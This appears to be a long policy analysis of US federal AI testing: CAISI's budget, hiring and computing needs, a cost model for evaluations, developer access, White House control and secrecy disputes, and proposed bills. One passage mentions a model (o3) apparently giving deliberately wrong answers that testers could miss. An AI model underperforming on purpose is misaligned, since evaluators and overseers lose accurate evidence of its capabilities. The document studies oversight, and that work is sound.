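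The case for waiting is that many current methods are not good enough to standardize. If a standard written in 2024 had named SWE-bench Verified as the test for coding ability, buyers might still require it after OpenAI found many of its tasks faulty. Committees revise standards slowly, and vendors who have paid to comply tend to resist changes. NIST seems to share the concern, since it asks for zero-draft topics that are "mature enough for standardization".

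But people rely on tests even while they wait for a standard. A procurement officer choosing an agent this year will use whatever scores are available, and most of those come from the developers. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may also have to decide whether a developer tested its product with reasonable care. Common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but American courts don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios even though few tugs carried them. Without an independent standard, though, the court would have to choose between experts hired by the two sides.

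The argument for waiting to standardize is strongest for fixed sets of tasks and attacks, which go out of date quickly, and much weaker for definitions, documentation, logs and the reporting of uncertainty. A requirement to record the model version and the number of attempts will still make sense when today's benchmarks are useless. NIST's choice to begin with documentation and a general framework therefore seems right, even though it leaves the hardest questions open.

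If a standard is general, a vendor can follow it, choose an easy test and advertise that it complies. Buyers can protect themselves in the contract. For example, an agency could require the vendor to follow the general standard, then name the specific hijacking test in an annex, with its version, the minimum effort and who will run it. When the test goes out of date, the agency can replace the annex without waiting for a committee to revise the standard.

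## What would national testing capacity require in money, people and computing?

An agency can require a hijacking test in a contract only if someone builds the test, runs it and replaces it when newer models make it obsolete. CAISI does this work for the most advanced models on about $10 million a year. Its supporters in Congress want to give it up to ten times as much, but judging by NIST's budget figures, hiring enough qualified people will probably be at least as hard as finding the money.

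### What Congress gives CAISI

For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, a statement accompanying the spending law sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $55 million is therefore a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, and the $10 million is a maximum for the center. Some accounts give CAISI's budget as $10 million and others as $55 million. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), written for a company that helps people apply for grants, calls the whole $55 million CAISI's operating budget, although its own breakdown assigns $45 million of it to wider NIST research.

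NIST's total for 2026 is similarly misleading. The administration asked for $831.9 million (NIST, 2025), and Congress provided $1.85 billion. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of this was for projects that members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million.

For fiscal 2027, the administration wants more money for CAISI and less for most of the rest of NIST. The House committee would give CAISI a smaller increase:

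| | 2026 | 2027, administration's request | 2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $27 million | Up to $15 million |
| NIST laboratory programs | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million |
| Upkeep of NIST's buildings | $128 million | $88 million | $88 million |

The $27 million comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which puts CAISI's current base at $11 million. Gates and Szakal give $28 million, probably because they include the inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) would also have CAISI spend part of its $15 million on grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location. That could leave little more for testing models than CAISI has now.

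Fiscal 2027 began in October without a full-year budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that a stopgap law, due to expire on December 11, was holding spending at 2026 levels. Stopgap laws usually prevent agencies from starting or expanding programs, so CAISI can't plan on either increase until Congress passes a full-year bill.

Congress is also debating how much CAISI should get in later years. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization sets how much Congress may give, but CAISI would get the money only through a separate appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte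 called the amount "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more than $20 million but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill.

Obernolte acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, which suggests that neither figure came from a detailed estimate. He has since kept to the higher one. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, a broader AI bill that he hopes to pass before the new Congress meets on January 3 would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In an April 2026 letter to U.S. House members, 26 advocacy groups, universities, companies and other organizations asked Congress to increase both the $55 million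 and the $10 million, but they named no amounts.

The closest foreign comparison is the UK's AISI. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI's is about $80 million. CAISI's budget excludes the rest of NIST's AI research and the salaries of experts whom other agencies lend through the TRAINS Taskforce, while AISI's also pays for research by outside groups, so the real gap in testing resources is probably smaller than eight to one. The gap still affects testing. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, they used the cyber range that AISI had built.

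### Finding the people

NIST would use part of the requested increase to create 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. The most senior posts pay $169,279 a year, and most of the others pay $143,913. Leading AI companies commonly offer experienced researchers several times as much, particularly with shares included. NIST can offer its testers the chance to work with secret material and unreleased models from several rival developers, but two years of that experience would also make them attractive hires for the companies.

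NIST's 2025 budget figures show how hard it can be to turn money into staff. Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI that year, but NIST committed only $38 million of it. NIST had 81 authorized AI posts and got 67 person-years of work from them. The submission doesn't explain the shortfall, but a government-wide hiring freeze was in force for much of the year. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by spending $70 million on AI, including money left over from 2025. If it had the same trouble hiring again, a larger appropriation would mostly have increased the amount left over.

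The administration's staff cuts in 2025 also reduced the number of people CAISI could borrow from the rest of NIST. Authorized posts in NIST's laboratory programs fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. AI was the only area to gain posts, rising from 81 to 93. Cybersecurity and communications together lost 27 posts, and basic measurement lost 120. AI testers need security engineers and statisticians as well as AI researchers, so cuts elsewhere in NIST can weaken AI testing even while the AI testing budget grows. Congress has tried to limit further losses. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the 2026 spending package barred agencies from cutting more than 5% of a program's staff or funding without congressional approval.

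Hiring rules matter as well as pay. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too because the right number wasn't yet clear. A cap makes some sense for a small office, but it would not suit one with a budget of $100 million, much of which would have to go to specialists.

Some tests also require staff with security clearances, which contractors can't easily supply. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, argued in November that outside testing organizations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is promoting a bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute, because a background investigation can take many months even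 when a firm can recruit a good hacker in weeks.

NIST assumes that even if it gets everything it asked for, the new posts will be empty for a quarter of the first year. It expects the extra $16 million to raise CAISI's published test reports in 2027 from four to eight, and to twelve a year by 2029. That works out at $4 million for each additional report in the first year. This isn't the price of a test, because CAISI doesn't publish most of its evaluations and would spend some of the money on research.

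### Computing and buildings

Testers can often rent the computing they need. If a model runs on its developer's servers, they pay for each use. For example, the median cost of a run on AISI's "Zero Energy" cyber range was $168. But testers have to provide the machines when they test a model from its weights. NIST's requested increase includes $1.8 million for equipment, which would buy five servers with eight leading AI chips each, at an assumed price of around $350,000 per server. These could run a few copies of a large open model, but would be slow to complete thousands of long agent runs.

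Other federal programs have far more computing. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop, although its director says funding limits the program. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing and data, received $30 million for 2026, three times CAISI's maximum funding. NIST might be able to borrow computing from such programs for its unclassified tests. The House Appropriations Committee has also encouraged NIST to support computing testbeds at universities.

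Borrowing computers is much harder for classified tests, because the model has to run on a computer approved for that level of secrecy. The NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories have suitable computers but bought them for other work. CAISI would need to reserve time on these machines or buy its own. NIST's breakdown of the requested increase has no separate line for classified computing, so it is unclear which option it plans to take.

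New secure rooms would also have to compete for money with repairs to NIST's existing buildings. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2023 that the poor condition of NIST's facilities was hampering its research. For 2027, NIST requested $87.8 million for facilities. Gates and Szakal show that $53.8 million of this would cover annual operating costs, and most of the rest would go to work such as replacing roofs, modernizing elevators and fixing heating and cooling systems. The request includes nothing for new construction or major renovations. Problems such as leaking roofs disrupt software testing less than they disrupt measurements of tiny electrical currents, but AI testers still need reliable power, cooling and rooms where they can handle secrets.

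### How quickly tests wear out

A building may last for decades, but a test of advanced AI may be useful for only a year or so. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. This took about 14 months. (Epoch had corrected the set in between and reduced it to 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but that hardly affects the conclusion.)

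Tests of agents have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Once a model can do most of the shorter tasks, its estimated ability depends on the few long ones.

Longer tasks are also more expensive to create. Suppose the testers time three experts on each task and pay them $100 an hour. Timing a 16-hour task would then cost $4,800, and timing a 160-hour task, which is a month of full-time work, would cost $48,000. Timing 50 of these month-long tasks would cost $2.4 million, not including the cost of testing any models. Testers could ask experts to estimate the times instead, as AISI does for many of its cyber tasks, but this makes the comparison with people less reliable.

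The shorter a test's useful life, the more staff an agency needs to keep its tests current. If a cyber range takes one team five months to build, as AISI's "Zero Energy" range did, the team can keep nearly three ranges current when each is useful for 14 months, but only one when each is useful for five. Even five months may be optimistic for cyber tests, since models solved "Zero Energy" the first time AISI used it. Simple tests of whether an agent follows an airline's refund policy will probably last longer, because the agency mainly has to keep the answers secret and correct mistakes.

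### A rough estimate for one year

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a year of testing would cost. The computing would cost M × F × n × c, where M is the number of model versions tested, F is the number of kinds of failure, n is the number of runs for each combination and c is the cost of a run. The testers' time and the time to build new tests would add to that.

| Input | Value | Basis |
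|---|---|---|
| Model versions (M) | 20 | Assumption, in line with CAISI's 40-odd evaluations in its first two years or so |
| Kinds of failure (F) | 6 | The six kinds described earlier |
| Runs per combination (n) | 300 | Enough, if all are clean, to put a failure rate below about 1 in 100 |
| Cost per run (c) | $168 for cyberattacks, $10 for the other five | AISI's median for GPT-6.2 Astra; the $10 is an assumption |
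| Testers' time | Two person-months per combination | Assumption |
| New tests | Two a year for each kind of failure | Assumption, based on how quickly tests wear out |
| Work on each new test | Five people for five months | AISI's five months; the team size is an assumption |
| Cost of a person-year | $232,000 | NIST's top listed salary, plus benefits at the 37% implied by its request |

Computing costs 20 × 300 × ($168 + 5 × $10), or about $1.3 million. Testing 120 combinations of model and failure takes 20 person-years and costs $4.6 million. Building 12 new tests takes another 25 person-years and costs $5.8 million. The total is $11.7 million, 89% of it for people.

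Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Change | Computing | Testing staff | New tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| 3,000 runs instead of 300 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Four new tests per kind of failure | 1.3 | 4.6 | 11.6 | 17.5 |
| Staff cost three times as much | 1.3 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| 100 model versions instead of 20 | 6.5 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 35.5 |

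Staff are the largest cost in every case except the one with 3,000 runs, the number testers would need to show that a failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In that case, computing costs only slightly more than staff, assuming that language models read nearly all the additional logs. If people read 5% of those logs at half an hour each, the work would take about four more person-years and cost nearly $1 million.

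The least certain input is probably the two person-months of testing time. A tester who already has working software for a customer-service test might need only a few days to run a new model, but getting the best performance out of a model in a new cyber range could take much longer. The $10 cost per run is also a guess, but it would have to reach about $314 before computing cost as much as staff. The price of using AI of a given capability tends to fall, although testers will want to give the newest models longer tasks.

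The estimate leaves out several large expenses, including laboratory trials with novices, field trials, secure rooms, classified computers, managers and all of NIST's work on standards. NIST's request gives a rough idea of how much these could add. Pay and benefits for the 34 new posts make up about a third of the requested increase, and the rest is for research contracts, equipment, utilities and other expenses. If the 45 person-years in the estimate needed the same proportion of other spending, the total would be about $33 million.

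By that measure, the $20 million in the House bill would be too little to test 20 model versions a year for all six kinds of failure, though it could pay for thorough work on two or three of them. A budget of $100 million is easier to justify if CAISI tests many more models, looks for rare failures and pays closer to what companies do. Making all four changes in the table would raise the estimate to about $170 million, even without the omitted expenses. It would also require about 150 full-time specialists, when all of NIST's AI work was budgeted for 82 person-years in 2026. CAISI couldn't hire that many people in a year, so it would make more sense to increase its budget as it recruits and trains them than to raise it to $100 million immediately.

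## Can a government tester obtain access and remain independent?

Even with enough money and staff, CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The administration can also replace CAISI's director and stop its publications. CAISI ran into both limits in 2026. A tester closer to the White House may find it easier to get models from developers but harder to publish results that the White House dislikes.

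### What a developer can withhold

Because CAISI's agreements are voluntary, each developer largely decides how much access CAISI gets, including how long it can test. Suppose testers get a model for two weeks, and the developer's usage limits let them run only one long attack at a time. They could finish 21 runs if each took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on AISI's "Zero Energy" range. If none showed a particular failure, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 13%. CAISI and AISI repaired their setup and repeated the test with o1, but these testers would have little time to do that.

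Testers can see from the logs which tasks a model refused, but without a version that has its safeguards removed, they can only guess how many of those tasks it could have solved. If a model refuses 60% of the tasks in a hacking test and solves half of the rest, it scores 20%. If it could also have solved half of the tasks it refused, someone who gets around the safeguards would succeed on 50% of the tasks, two and a half times as often as the score suggests.

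Developers can also withhold details of training. A developer can search its training data for the test questions, but outsiders without that data can only look for signs of memorization in the model's answers. Testers who can't see the model's reasoning may miss deliberately wrong answers like o3's.

Finally, a developer may not submit a model for testing. Companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. A reassuring result for a public model is no evidence about a stronger internal one. Testers who reach a public model through the developer's servers also can't verify that customers will get the same version.

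A tester that depends on developers' consent could also soften its findings, because embarrassing a developer may get it less time with the next model. Both sides can know this without discussing it. Nothing public shows that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described flaws that government testers found. But the companies chose which flaws to describe. OpenAI has also lobbied on CAISI's behalf, according to a June Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI may value CAISI's technical skill, or it may prefer CAISI to security agencies that could delay its releases. In either case, relying on the companies it tests for political support puts a tester in an awkward position.

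A tester can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that in September the White House asked both companies not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. Earlier that month, Anthropic had kept its Mythos 5.1 model from all organizations outside the United States, according to AISI's director. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it has not lost all access.

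Americans would also lose information about American models if AISI were shut out, because AISI publishes more about them than CAISI does. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws that AISI found and none from CAISI. The public can't tell whether CAISI found fewer flaws or its findings are secret.

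### Tests in which neither side hands over its secrets

Some access problems are technical. A hospital may want to know how well a model reads its patient records, but it can't send the records to the developer, and the developer won't send it the model. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops free software for such situations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the goal as rigorous evaluation even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

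OpenMined's main tool is PySyft. In its basic setup, the data owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives researchers a fake dataset in the same format. The researchers use the fake data to write their analysis code, then submit the code to the owner. The owner reads it, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. This protects the data, but not a model that the researchers would have to send with their code.

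One way to protect both is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The model owner and the data owner agree on a test program and on what it may output, such as an average score.
2. They load the program into the enclave.
3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program, and each side checks that it matches the program they agreed on.
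4. Each side sends its model or data in encrypted form, with a key that only this enclave can use.
5. The program runs the model on the questions, outputs the score and deletes everything else.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip could expose everything. Another method, *secure multiparty computation*, relies on mathematics instead. The owner of a secret number splits it into shares that look random. In arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99, for example, 7 can be split into 63 and 44, and neither share reveals anything without the other. If two computers each hold one share of several secret numbers, each can add up its own shares, and the two totals together give the sum of the secret numbers. Multiplying requires the computers to exchange extra messages, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token, so enclaves are more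 practical for frontier models. NIST didn't specify in its announcement which method CAISI will use.

Either method could help AITE by letting NIST test a commercial model without giving its developer the questions. But a protected computation can't show whether the questions are good or the answer key is right. It also conflicts with the advice to read the logs, because if only a score comes out, nobody can see whether the model cheated, refused or misunderstood the task. NIST and the developer could agree to release some of the logs, but logs contain the test questions and can reveal a lot about the model.

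The scores can also leak information. A developer that submits hundreds of slightly different models and sees each score might gradually work out which answers score well, so the tester has to limit attempts or make the scores less precise. Agents are even harder to test in an enclave because they need websites and other services outside it.

The agreement covers research, and NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards on subjects such as measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. It gives developers no new reason to take part, though it removes one excuse for declining.

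### Changes at the top

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days in April, according to a letter from a Democratic congressman to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). A Commerce official said the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities (Mitchell, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to its feud with Anthropic. Those officials are unnamed, so the motive is less certain than the removal.

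His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned on July 20 after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official, the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, and that it expected to announce a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. He still held both jobs in early November, according to the Associated Press.

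Between these departures, the White House took more control of what CAISI publishes. In May, it had CAISI take down its online announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished Executive Order 14409. In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

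Members of both parties objected. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that CAISI's research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration restricts access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Khanna's letter followed ten days later.

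On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

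This arrangement depended heavily on individuals, and one of them, Sean Cairncross, soon left. Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump* reports that Trump said he hadn't thought Cairncross was "good enough", while a person close to Cairncross said he had resigned. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is to replace him.

### What stopped and what continued

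The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is too strong, because some of its work continued to appear:

| Work | After the June instruction |
|---|---|
| Tests of frontier models | Continued internally |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Two appeared in July; CAISI's page featured nothing newer in late November |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Missing from recent assessments, according to Khanna |
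| Detailed reports on unreleased American models | None, but the last ones date from 2024 |
| Guidance and methods | Continued, including the October incident practices and the November draft on measuring uplift |
| Research with companies | Continued, including DualChem in October |

The halt therefore seems to have been partial, and at least for Chinese models it was brief. It also changed less for American models than the headlines implied, because CAISI hadn't been publishing detailed pre-release reports on them.

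The missing propaganda findings are harder to explain. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) cites news reports that CAISI had stopped including them. An administration that wanted to flatter American companies would have had reason to keep the findings, since they made Chinese competitors look bad. CAISI may have dropped them for the sake of diplomacy with China or to free scarce staff time for cyber tests, but it hasn't given a reason in its publications.

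### Political control or better coordination?

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter favors secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Burns's removal gives critics some grounds for concern, because if an administration can dismiss a director over a former employer, the next director has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

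Others expect CAISI to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions. The problem was real, since CAISI and the NSA both test models' hacking skills. Kratsios also supports a larger budget, and told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly to recruit experts for temporary tours of duty, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.

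The administration's treatment of Anthropic in June is the best evidence that CAISI lacked influence where it was in the government. The administration temporarily blocked foreign access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, but its evaluation had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House also left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its new program for coordinating reports of software flaws.

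Both sides could be right, since CAISI could gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to disagree with them in public. CAISI would provide good evidence of its independence by publishing a result that embarrassed a company the White House favors or undercut a decision the White House had already made. Its published assessments since June have been of Chinese models, so they don't settle the question.

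### The records dispute

The dispute over Executive Order 14409's testing framework shows how little outsiders can check. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often opposes the administration in court, requested the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program in August, then sued on September 1. Writing on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order disclaims any power to license models, but the block on Anthropic's models shows that the administration has other ways to restrict them.

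A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The remark suggests that at least some of the material was unclassified at the time. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then narrowed the request.

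On October 30, the government refused the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on November 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's account of the letter and its index, the government withheld all 30 records it had found:

| Records | Pages | Grounds |
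|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged internal communications |
| A May draft of an executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

The earliest message is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so the government was apparently approving partners before it had finished the rules. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the grounds are valid.

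The case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names, because a list of companies that hold a powerful unreleased model would help anyone who wanted to steal it. But if the names are secret, companies that didn't get early access can't check whether the government chose fairly. The case for withholding the legal authority is weaker. Confidential legal advice may be privileged, but an attacker gains nothing from knowing which law the government relies on.

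### What can safely be published?

Publishing different parts of a test carries different risks:

| Material | Risk if published | What outsiders can't do if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Models learn them, and the test loses its value | Find mistakes in the answer key |
| Details of a working attack | Criminals use it before a fix exists | Confirm that the flaw was real |
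| The threshold for a covered model | Attackers learn what the government can detect | Check whether it treats companies alike |
| Method, number of attempts and computing budget | Usually small | Judge what a low score means |
| Error rates and uncertainty | Usually small | Compare models or tell a real difference from luck |
| Conclusions | May advertise a dangerous model | Act on the result or challenge it |

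Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. That objection is hard to answer because Congress regularly oversees classified programs, so the government can keep the benchmark from the public without keeping it from everyone outside the executive branch.

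Testers can also publish some information and withhold the rest. In the o1 evaluation, AISI withheld its biology results, but the two institutes published their methods, the number of attempts and most of their scores. Other information can be published later. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws before describing them, and a tester can release old questions once it stops using them. Deciding what to publish is harder for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't recall the copies, and reporting a serious danger would show malicious users which model to get.

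Secrecy also has a commercial cost. The five Democratic senators warned that customers may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process can suddenly cut off American ones. The senators gave no figures, and buyers also choose Chinese models for their low prices. But a company deciding whether to build its business on an American model can reasonably want to know what could make the government restrict that model.

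CAISI could reduce suspicion by deciding what it will publish before it sees the results. If it always released the method, the error rates and a short conclusion within, say, 90 days of a model's release, a missing report would be obvious and someone would have to explain it. At present, officials can withhold a report because it is dangerous or embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which.

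## What ways of enlarging federal testing capacity have been proposed?

CAISI can publish results only for models that it has had the access and time to test. Five proposals would add testers, improve their access or bring in outsiders to check the work:

| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | What gives access to models | Failures covered | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed program (TEST AI Act) | NIST and the Energy Department | Their existing budgets, unless Congress adds money | Nothing new | Errors, leaks, bias and other faults in systems that agencies use | Testbeds arrive late and without money |
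| CAISI written into law (Obernolte's bill) | CAISI | Congress | Voluntary agreements | Cyberattacks, weapons, planted instructions, jailbreaks | Developers refuse |
| Mandatory review (American AI Security Act) | The NSA | The government | A legal duty | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Reviews delay releases or never finish |
| Outside assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | Nonprofit research centers | The Defense Department | The voluntary process of Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattacks | Assessors depend on the department whose work they check |
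| Private auditors (White House accord and state laws) | Auditing firms | Developers | A contract or state law | Weak internal controls, including over agents | Auditors try to please their clients |

In early December 2026, the accord was in effect as a voluntary commitment, and none of the federal bills had become law.

### A testbed program at NIST and the Energy Department

NIST's director may already build AI testbeds under the CHIPS and Science Act. The *TEST AI Act of 2025* (S. 1633) would require a pilot program. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced it in May 2025 with two Republicans and two other Democrats. The pilot would find out whether testbeds are a practical way to develop measurement standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use. The bill sets out these steps:

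1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and Energy secretaries sign an agreement that gives NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff, facilities and other resources.
2. Within 90 days of that agreement, the Commerce Secretary sets up a working group of up to ten people from the two departments, NIST, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran can't join.
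3. Within a year, the group writes a strategy, and the Commerce Department publishes it.
4. Within two years of the bill becoming law, NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy, in collaboration with the Energy Department.
5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration, NIST's director reports to Congress on the findings and on what money, staff and legislation the program needs.

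The strategy must identify the standards needed for at least eight properties: reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security, privacy, bias in data, and the limits of what a system is suitable for. It must also name the first applications and a way to judge the pilot. This scope is much broader than CAISI's work on weapons and hacking. A testbed for benefit claims, for example, would suit it well, and federal agencies need one more than another hacking test.

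The bill's deadlines could leave little time to develop testbeds. If the first three steps take as long as the bill allows, the strategy will be finished after 635 days, leaving 95 days to develop testbeds that follow it. AISI needed longer than that for a single cyber range. NIST could start early on the parts that any testbed needs, such as logging and isolation, but it couldn't sensibly choose the tasks until the working group had chosen the applications.

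A more basic objection is that the bill gives NIST no money and little new authority. Its supporters can reply that an agency is more likely to act when the law sets a deadline than when it only permits action, and that NIST could borrow computers and specialists from the national laboratories instead of paying for its own. Borrowing would help, but the bill lets the Energy Secretary decide how much access is necessary, and the laboratories have their own work to do. The program also wouldn't give NIST a new right to test commercial models. Agencies could write that right into their contracts, which might be enough for a program focused on systems they already use.

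An earlier version, the *TEST AI Act of 2023*, would have amended NIST's existing testbed provision to improve coordination between agencies. According to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, the Senate Commerce Committee formally reported the bill on December 17, 2024, and it went onto the Senate's calendar, but the Senate did not vote on it before the Congress ended about two weeks later. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1633* still listed the 2025 bill as waiting in the same committee in the summer of 2026.

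congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would combine a center like CAISI with an interagency testbed program. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have the National Science Foundation join NIST and the Energy Department in running testbeds. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the program would include a hackathon to test models in public.

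### CAISI with a basis in law

The executive branch created CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary could close it without a vote in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would change that. He introduced it on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

As introduced, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the center most of the duties it has now, including comparisons of American and foreign models and voluntary agreements with developers. A revised text that the House Science Committee (2026) posted before the vote keeps the agreements voluntary and excludes companies in adversary countries. The center would get no power to regulate.

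Several of the bill's provisions address problems CAISI ran into in 2026. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would make it harder to leave CAISI out of decisions like the one on Anthropic's models. The center would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, whereas the equivalent threshold under Executive Order 14409 is secret.

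The bill would also let the center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The rough estimate for testing 20 model versions a year was 45 person-years, so most testers would still be on ordinary government pay.

The confidentiality rules are more troubling because they might let a developer block an embarrassing report. Anything a developer gives the center would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent. The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", but the bill doesn't specify whether the result of testing an unreleased model counts as the developer's information and so requires consent.

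Critics of voluntary testing can fairly object that the bill lets developers decide what access testers get. The best reply is that cooperation can get testers more than a legal minimum would. Anthropic gave government testers design documents and live classifier scores, which a legislator might not think to require. The bill encourages such sharing by barring federal, state and local governments from using what a developer shares to regulate the related activity. That is a reasonable offer to companies that want to cooperate, but it doesn't give testers access when a company refuses.

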